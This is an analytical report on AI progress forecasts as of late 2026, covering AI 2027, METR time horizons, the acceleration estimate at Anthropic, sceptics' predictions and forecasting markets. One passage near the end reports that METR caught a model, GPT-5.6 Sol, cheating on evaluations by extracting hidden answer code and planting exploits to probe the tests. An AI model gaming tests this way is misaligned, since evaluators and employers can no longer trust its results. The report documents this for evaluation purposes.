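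### From longer tasks to a remote worker

The forecast starts with METR's time horizons. By AI 2027's figures, these had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. AI 2027 calculated that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years.

The forecast depends heavily on the doublings speeding up. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour in March 2025. If it doubles every four months, after two years it reaches 64 hours, which is less than two working weeks. To reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in the same time, it would have to double 11 times, or about once every two months.

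AI 2027 then estimates how much longer it would take to get from METR's tidy tasks to real engineering. It gives a range of dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and more cheaply. In the story, it arrives in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the speed at which its algorithms improve, because researchers still need computing power for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. By June, its algorithms are improving at ten times the normal speed.

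The remote worker arrives four months after the coder because OpenBrain is mainly trying to automate its own research. Coding is also easier to train, because a computer can quickly check whether a program works, while it may take months to find out whether a bookkeeper handled an odd payment correctly. Once it has automated coding, OpenBrain can quickly produce training exercises for harder skills, such as choosing research projects and coordinating large teams.

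In AI 2027, the release date is partly a business decision. OpenBrain keeps its best model in-house and releases a smaller one when its competitors start to catch up. An automated coder could therefore exist for some time before an ordinary company could hire anything like it.

### What had happened by December 2026

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025: agents exist but are unreliable and little used | Met |
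| Early 2026: AI automates coding and speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% | Partly met |
| Late 2026: AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work | Partly met |
| July 2027: a cheap AI remote worker is on sale | Not yet due |

The first prediction was very accurate. ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 and lost most of its users within months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They thought this part had held up well, but admitted that people hadn't used coding agents especially heavily through Slack or Teams.

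The third prediction is harder to judge. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found lower employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and freelance marketplaces have lost many of their cheapest jobs. Both fit the prediction, but neither shows how many of the losses AI caused.

On the fourth point, the agents of late 2026 still fell far short of the standard in the story. Epoch AI tested six models in November, and none met its standard for its own staff.

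### Why 80% of the code isn't 80% of the work

The best evidence for the second prediction comes from the companies. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code, and Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. These figures support the claim that AI would automate much of the coding, but they show little about how much faster the companies' research went.

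The share of code written by an agent doesn't show how much a programmer's own work has changed. Suppose a programmer used to write 1,000 lines of code a month. If she now writes 200 and an agent writes 800, the agent's share is 80% and total output is the same. If she still writes 1,000 and the agent adds 4,000, its share is also 80%, but total output is five times as large. In either case, she may spend most of her day deciding what to build, reviewing the agent's code and finding out why something broke.

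Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concluded in a METR note that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the code is as good as before and no wordier, and others at METR disagreed with it.

A comment on Kwa's note describes the opposite extreme, in which every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If a researcher spends half her time on each, even instant coding would only double her output and the amount of code she merged. Since Anthropic's code grew eightfold, researchers must be using more code for each project, perhaps to test more ideas, or the extra code must be longer or less valuable.

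A METR survey (2026) asked people separately about speed, meaning how much less time tasks take, and value, meaning how much their team or its leaders would value the work. An engineer who builds an unwanted dashboard in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster but added no value.

### What 65% of the predicted pace means

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that quantitative measures of AI progress had advanced during 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At a pace of 50%, something the scenario placed six months after publication would take a year.

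AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, or at about a third of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast, with OpenAI's annualised revenue reaching about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reportedly passed the $55 billion predicted for the leading company that year.

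Their preferred method, which averages categories of prediction, gave an overall figure between 58% and 66%. Taking the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which they didn't want to dominate the result. In July 2026, they revised their estimate for 2025 to "more like 75%".

The remote worker in AI 2027 goes on sale 27 months after the story's publication. If everything continued at a given fraction of the story's pace, it would arrive 27 divided by that fraction months after publication.

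| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Remote worker on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the story | 27 | July 2027 |
| 84%, the highest average | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75%, the revised estimate | 36 | April 2028 |
| 65%, the original estimate | 41.5 | September 2028 |
| 58%, the lowest average | 46.5 | February 2029 |

Even the slowest pace delays the remote worker by less than two years. But this calculation assumes that the pace stays constant through every step of the scenario, including the step from coding to office work, on which 2025 provided almost no evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power to grow more slowly in later years. Their estimate of the period in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing people was late 2027 to mid-2029 before they allowed for this slowdown, and mid-2028 to mid-2030 after.

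### METR's visit to Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the pace won't stay constant. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much this was happening. It looked at scores and computing power for unreleased models, interviewed about 15 key staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that improves its own successors).

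METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Many reports quoted a narrower figure of 1.9 times, which measures how much faster Anthropic's models have gained points on an index of benchmarks since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because AI didn't cause all of that increase, the figure doesn't measure how much AI has sped up research. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

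Anthropic staff had reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant while people ran the research, though there were signs that agents working alone would soon contribute more.

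METR listed other reasons for caution. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic's later estimate, which Zvi reports as 1.88 times, is close to METR's but isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from Anthropic's own index.

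### The authors' latest dates

The authors first moved their dates later, then earlier again. In July 2025 they postponed their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. By February 2026 Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

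On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. In the original story, it arrives in August 2027, a month after the remote worker goes on sale.

They reasoned that if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the story. A rough check gives a lead of about three months. In the story, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so an overall speed of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast. The story reaches that level around January 2027, and METR's estimate was for October 2026. Their more detailed model may explain the difference.

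The 75% estimate averages many measures over 2025, while this lead concerns only how much AI speeds up progress in late 2026, so the two don't contradict each other. But the gap is wide, since at 75% of the pace, October 2026 would correspond to May 2026 in the story, not March 2027.

The new forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Amodei had called for a slowdown that autumn, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, though Trump and Nvidia's chief executive did not. If a laboratory keeps its AI researcher to itself, small companies can't hire it, so a remote worker they can hire could come much later.

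### Objections to the method

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accepted one major criticism of their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), writing that relying on time horizons "has huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs to replace a company's coders, or whether any horizon would be long enough, and forecasters disagree about how quickly the trend will accelerate. For example, a trajectory that matches the AI 2027 story reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026 in the team's first model, and about a year in their newer one.

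Their preferred replacement starts from how much AI speeds up coding. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI in January and twice as fast in July, the gain has doubled from 0.5 to 1 in six months. On that trend, they would work three times as fast the next January and five times as fast the following July. They extend the trend until a company would rather fire its programmers than stop using AI for coding.

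This method answers the objection about horizons, but it needs good measurements of the speed-up, and these are scarce. In METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. When METR ran a later study, 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR (2026) therefore considers its newer estimate of the speed-up probably too low.

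The weak data also affected AI 2027's grades. Its prediction for AI's effect on research scored only 17%, mostly because its authors had overestimated the effect in early 2025, before the story began, as one of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts. In replies on the AI Futures Project blog, they said this arguably made the grade too harsh and that they wished they had better estimates. They are probably right about the grade, but the same uncertainty applies to the trend they now extend into the future.

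Another objection is that benchmarks and coding speed may be poor guides to other work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, and calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. The AI 2027 forecast allowed extra time for the gap between METR's tasks and real engineering, but that is separate from the gap between engineering and other office work. METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't settle this, because the index it used covers well-specified tasks.

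Some critics have made dated forecasts of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* called the story "way off" and predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast now depends heavily on what "meaningfully" means. Zvi thinks the AI 2027 team's latest update is in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

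## The forecasters who expected slower progress

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Gary Marcus each argued that agents were much further from doing a person's job than the AI laboratories claimed. Panels of experts and amateur forecasters also made numerical forecasts of how quickly AI would improve.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave his forecast in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thought "decade of agents" was more accurate than the "year of agents" others were talking about. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. He used Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, but said people didn't give them an employee's work because "they just don't work". He said the models weren't intelligent enough, couldn't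 operate a computer properly, and couldn't remember what they were told. He expected fixing all this to take about a decade.

Karpathy's estimate of a decade rests on little evidence. When Patel asked why he hadn't said one year or 50, Karpathy answered that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that after about 15 years in the field a decade felt right. He spent part of that time at OpenAI, working on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He now thinks the attempt came far too early, because the agent earned rewards too rarely to learn anything. Developers had to build good language models first. That experience is a decent reason to expect that other pieces are still missing, but it doesn't show whether finding them will take three years or ten.

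Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about coding almost at once. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* reports that he still thought they needed human direction, judgement and oversight.

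By Karpathy's own account, his forecast failed within two months as a claim about programming tasks. As a claim about agents filling a role, it is still unsettled, because an agent that writes good code under supervision is not yet an intern and the forecast runs until about 2035. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard the interview, and he noticed that Karpathy defined agents differently than he did.

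### Marcus's list for 2025

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, sorted his forecasts by confidence. He was highly confident that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, probably less than 5%. With medium confidence, he expected companies to keep experimenting with AI but to be tentative about using it widely in production.

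Marcus gave his reasons in *AI agents hype versus reality redux*. He argued that an agent can't be reliable while the model behind it hallucinates (presents false statements as fact), and that nobody had a principled cure for this. He also said that an agent needs common sense, sound reasoning and enough understanding of people to infer what they want, and that generative AI had repeatedly struggled with these.

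Both high-confidence forecasts came true. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users in 2025, and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects. The exception for "very narrow" uses was slightly too restrictive, since coding was already a large use. The forecast about the workforce was fairly safe, because replacing even one worker in 20 within a year would have been an enormous change.

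Marcus scored his own high-confidence predictions in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* and counted 16 of 17 as correct. Several were close to certain, such as the prediction that copyright lawsuits would continue. For 2026 he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, but he made no dated prediction about agents at work. He expected to be less accurate than in 2025 because researchers had become more open to new approaches.

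His explanation has held up less well than his forecasts. Models still make confident mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra did in its experiment for Epoch AI. But if the reported score is right, Claude Fable 5.2 delivered acceptable work on two in five freelance projects even though hallucination remains unsolved. A client can look at a logo and reject it, so the designer doesn't always have to be right. Reliability matters much more when nobody checks the work, so his argument remains reasonable for whole roles rather than single projects.

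### Patel's argument from learning on the job

Patel (2025) wrote in June that he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast. The tools rewrote transcripts and picked out clips, and he rated them five out of ten. He still paid a person to do the transcripts because he couldn't teach a model his preferences.

A new hire improves through correction. Suppose the bookkeeper records a director's dinner with a supplier as travel, and the accountant tells her it was entertainment. She fixes the entry and gets better at spotting other mislabelled dinners, without a written rule for each case. After six months she needs much less correction.

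A deployed model doesn't change in this way, because the developer freezes its weights before release. Correction still works within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad, but after he had rewritten a paragraph and told the model what was wrong, it could start to give good ones. The model lost that understanding when the session ended, and the next session started with the same weights plus any notes the scaffold had kept.

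An agent that relies on notes can improve only as far as those notes capture the lesson. Patel found that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of a long session left out the reason for the change. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next, though no instructions would let a beginner play well on the first try.

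The saxophone is the weakest part of the argument, because playing one is a physical skill, whereas "this supplier always invoices late" fits in a short note. Patel (2025) gives a better example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replied that a job consists of many such small skills, which vary between laboratories and even from day to day, and that a separate training run for each would not be worthwhile.

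Patel and Karpathy also discussed a technical reason the notes matter so much. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per training token. It holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory.

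Patel attached dates to his argument, at which he would take an even bet.

- **2028:** an AI does his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing people by email for missing invoices.
- **2032:** an AI learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. After six months, for example, an AI video editor understands his channel as well as a human editor would.

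Patel also bet against Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who expected reliable computer-using agents by the end of 2026. They forecast that a user could tell an agent to do her taxes, and it would gather the receipts, ask her about doubtful expenses and file the return. In December 2025 Patel added that laboratories would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

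### Longer memory, better notes, retraining

One reply is that a model doesn't need to change its weights if it can read enough. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought that larger systems would eventually produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Some context windows could already hold about 25 novels, and a scaffold can look up what doesn't fit.

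The evidence from 2026 supports only part of this. Models can find a passage when a user asks for it, but Luna overlooked its own attendance policy, and some agents in *MerchantBench* kept relying on a mistaken note. Written instructions helped more in Anthropic's office shop, but the staff there had worked out what the agent needed to know.

Another reply is that the model could be retrained on its own work. In a comment on Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that *AI 2027* describes this happening gradually, with the laboratory updating its model weekly and later daily on data that includes records from real jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in another comment that people learn in much the same way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but he thought these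 were differences of degree.

The first of the two weaknesses Greenblatt identified was still serious in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed far more work than people did, so an agent trained on its verdicts would learn to repeat bad work.

Retraining also tends to overwrite what a network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit the damage by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones on top, but this works better for minor adjustments than for large new skills. In November 2025 Google published Nested Learning, a method in which some layers of a model change quickly and others slowly. The model Google tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just made the model forget "a little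 bit less".

Cost may be a further obstacle for small firms. Patel explains in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves thousands of requests at once. A large company could keep its own updated copy busy, but he estimates that a personal copy for one individual might need more than 100 times as much computing power. An AI bookkeeper for a company with 12 employees would face much the same problem, unless a small set of extra weights were enough. The company would also have to let the laboratory train on its ledgers.

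Some at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed, and Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Douglas's prediction looks wrong. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development and doubted that an AI limited to writing itself notes could do a whole job as well as a person.

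### How much work needs no learning

The most damaging reply to Patel is that a lot of paid work doesn't depend on learning on the job. Greenblatt thought other weaknesses held models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, they couldn't match a person who had three hours, which he blamed on poor planning and confusion. On that view, agents could improve a great deal without learning from their users.

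AI agents quickly got better at producing finished projects, as the rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows. The index's projects are unrelated, so an agent can learn little from one that would help with the next. These results are consistent with Patel's 2025 view that models might do many subtasks well and still be unable to work as employees. But he had also rated models five out of ten on simple writing tasks, the kind they should do best, and his essay gave readers little reason to expect such fast gains.

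In December 2025 Patel said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists did. He rejected the idea that slow adoption by firms explained the gap, because a skilled immigrant can start work at a new company almost at once, and a model with the same abilities would be even easier to take on. He argued that companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do knowledge work as people do.

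Their spending was still far below that in 2026, which supports his view. McKinsey's survey also supports it, since the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings didn't rise. But he had expected the laboratories to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning more than $100 billion a year, according to reported figures. Unless that growth stops, AI is becoming useful faster than the pessimists forecast.

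### What the panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey in which panelists give probabilities or estimates in successive waves of questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 1,022 members of the public.

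Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median leaves out considerable variation in the experts' forecasts, about half of which came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to revise its first report because it had misframed a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgements. According to a reader's update on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal published a full breakdown of the mistake.

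Two of the institute's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. The median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14%, and by 2026 a model had reached 33%. The median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the best model had reached just over three hours by May. If horizons kept doubling about every four months, they would have passed 3.4 hours about three weeks later, roughly half a year ahead of the forecast. Both forecasts concern coding, where agents were strongest, so the panel may have underestimated progress on other work by less.

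People who expect AI to improve quickly don't necessarily expect mass unemployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a separate survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public. In the working paper of the same name, the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. They expected only a small fall in the share of Americans in the labour force, about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway. They also expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official forecasts.

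The public predictions collected in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are similar. The median forecast is that US employment will rise by 1% by 2027, but fall by 0.5% by 2030 and by 4% by 2035. None of these dates has arrived.

In a survey by the website AI Digest, more than 400 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. According to Lifland, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better or worse than those who expected it later, so forecasting next year's benchmarks accurately doesn't show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

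Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, took part in the same survey and scored her own forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She was too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, forecasting about $17 billion a year against the survey's figure of $30.5 billion. For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached that by August, so this forecast is probably too low as well.

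Her other forecasts for the end of 2026 are closer to an assistant's work. She was about 80% confident that an agent could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, including invitations, replies, food and a cake within a budget. She thought it probably couldn't organise a typical wedding for 100, which requires going back and forth with caterers and photographers while updating a seating plan. She planned to rely partly on friends who know the models well to judge the outcomes, so the verdicts will be rough.

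### Bets on the Remote Labor Index

By early February 2026, about 20 traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, had bet in the market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* on the top score by the end of the year. No agent had then scored above 5%. The traders gave a 26% chance to a score below 20%, 42% to a score between 20% and 40%, and about 33% to anything higher. The median was about 30%.

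Fable 5.2's reported 41.3% is higher than the traders' best guess, but well within what they thought possible. They expected a roughly tenfold rise, which few readers of the index's first results would have predicted. The market may still settle on a lower figure. Under its rules, an agent can't spend more on computing than a person would charge for the same work, and Eli Lifland, who decides the result, could discount projects on which Fable 5.2 cost too much.

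A second market, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, put a 65% chance on 2027. It had only seven traders, and in March 2026 it still gave a 2% chance to 2025, which was already over. It is very weak evidence of informed opinion, although a projection from the odds also has the score reaching 80% in 2027.

### Verdicts on the sceptics

| Forecast | Latest date | Verdict |
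|---|---|---|
| Marcus: agents stay far from reliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Met |
| Marcus: AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | End of 2025 | Met |
| Karpathy: agents need about a decade to work, read as a task claim about coding | About 2035 | Missed, since they worked by December 2025 |
| Karpathy: the same forecast, read as a role claim | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Patel: no agent can reliably do a person's taxes | End of 2026 | Not yet due, by a few weeks |
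| Patel: an agent does a small business's taxes (even odds) | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Patel: an agent learns on the job like a person (even odds) | End of 2032 | Not yet due |

The sceptics were most accurate about 2025 and about whether agents could fill whole roles. They also had an advantage, because predictions that a large change won't happen within a year are usually right. Marcus and Newport deserve credit for resisting the enthusiasm of January 2025, but neither gave readers reason to expect that agents would improve so much in the following 12 months.

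Patel is likely to win his bet against the Anthropic researchers. The best agent on OSWorld 2.0 completed at most 44% of its tasks, and a tax return is at least as demanding as the expense claim in that test. Patel's own forecast for 2028 is bolder, and Kokotajlo pointed out that it was close to his own. They disagreed mainly about learning on the job. Kokotajlo expected it by the end of 2028 because he thought AI would speed up the necessary research. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes Kokotajlo's date more plausible than it was in 2025, but METR measured well-specified tasks, and nobody has yet defined what an AI video editor should know after six months on the job.

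## Whether forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence

So far, no forecast that agents would hold jobs has come true by its deadline, although agents' scores on individual tasks have risen very quickly. One explanation is that the forecasters saw agents do impressive things once and concluded that agents would soon be able to do them all year.

A forecaster mistook peak ability for sustained competence only if they used results from tasks with a definite end, such as benchmarks or demonstrations, to predict that agents would hold jobs, and gave no separate reason to think that success on those tasks would last. A forecaster who argued separately that lasting competence would arrive may still have been wrong, but did not make this mistake.

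### What the forecasters argued from

*AI 2027* relied on test scores more than any other forecast, because it extrapolated METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer also notes that people who shared the graph online often suggested that AI might soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Those people mistook peak ability for sustained competence, since the graph doesn't measure how well AI does a job.

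METR cautioned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced its time-horizon measure, that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled remote work such as executive assistance. It thought agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than doing any single step. *AI 2027* also allowed extra time for the gap between METR's tasks and real engineering, but it covered the gap between engineering and other office work in much less detail.

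Aschenbrenner also started from trends, but he listed the abilities that chatbots still lacked and gave a separate argument that developers would supply each one. The weakest of these arguments was that a model could learn a job by reading enough of the company's documents.

Altman, Weil and Clinton were mostly describing products. Altman cited no test result to support his view that agents might join the workforce, and his company was about to release an agent. Clinton worried about agents' passwords, which matter even if the agents are incompetent.

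Suleyman's test lists the steps from inventing a product to selling it, and he expected an AI to complete them within a year with a little help. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, went furthest. His company's assistant answered customers' short questions well, and a year later he said AI could already do every human job.

### How METR's curve works

A time horizon comes from a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a task takes skilled people. For each task, METR uses the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less. If it has no usable times, a researcher estimates how long the task would take. In a technical note on the method, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to this one:

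chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β), so when β is small, success falls gradually and the 80% horizon is much shorter than h.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a very wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's original task set, they were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. These two horizons imply a slope (β) of about 0.58 and are enough to calculate the rest of the logistic curve relating success rate to task length.

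| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

A newspaper could have reported either time horizon accurately. The longer one suggests that an agent can take over an afternoon's work, while the shorter one means that the agent fails one in five half-hour tasks. Most employers would care more about the shorter one, but a one-in-five failure rate is still far too high for work such as payroll, where mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

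The 50% and 80% horizons aren't separate measurements, because both come from the same curve. Failing a few very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A model with an average success rate of 50% may do much better on some tasks than on others. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who needed a task from the failing third could not get it done by having GPT-5 try again.

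### The latest horizons

METR's original estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task set and re-estimated 14 models (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a fitting error, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

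In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. METR gave no precise figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person at least that long. The model's 80% horizon was roughly three to four hours, with the figure of four coming from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

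When METR (2026) tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would have to pass. The model's time horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts. A careless evaluator could count results obtained this way as peak ability, even though an employee who worked like this would be a liability.

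The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. The check couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

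### From the test to work inside a company

The time horizon also depends on the type of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) called the original measure's focus on software and research an important limitation. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived screens poorly. Agents have since become much better at using computers, but a bookkeeper's day still includes many kinds of work whose horizons nobody has measured.

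Results from OpenAI's own researchers are a better check, because they give agents real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered even more than the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a person substantial effort to correct.

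Naam uses these figures to make the strongest case against the forecasts. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest.

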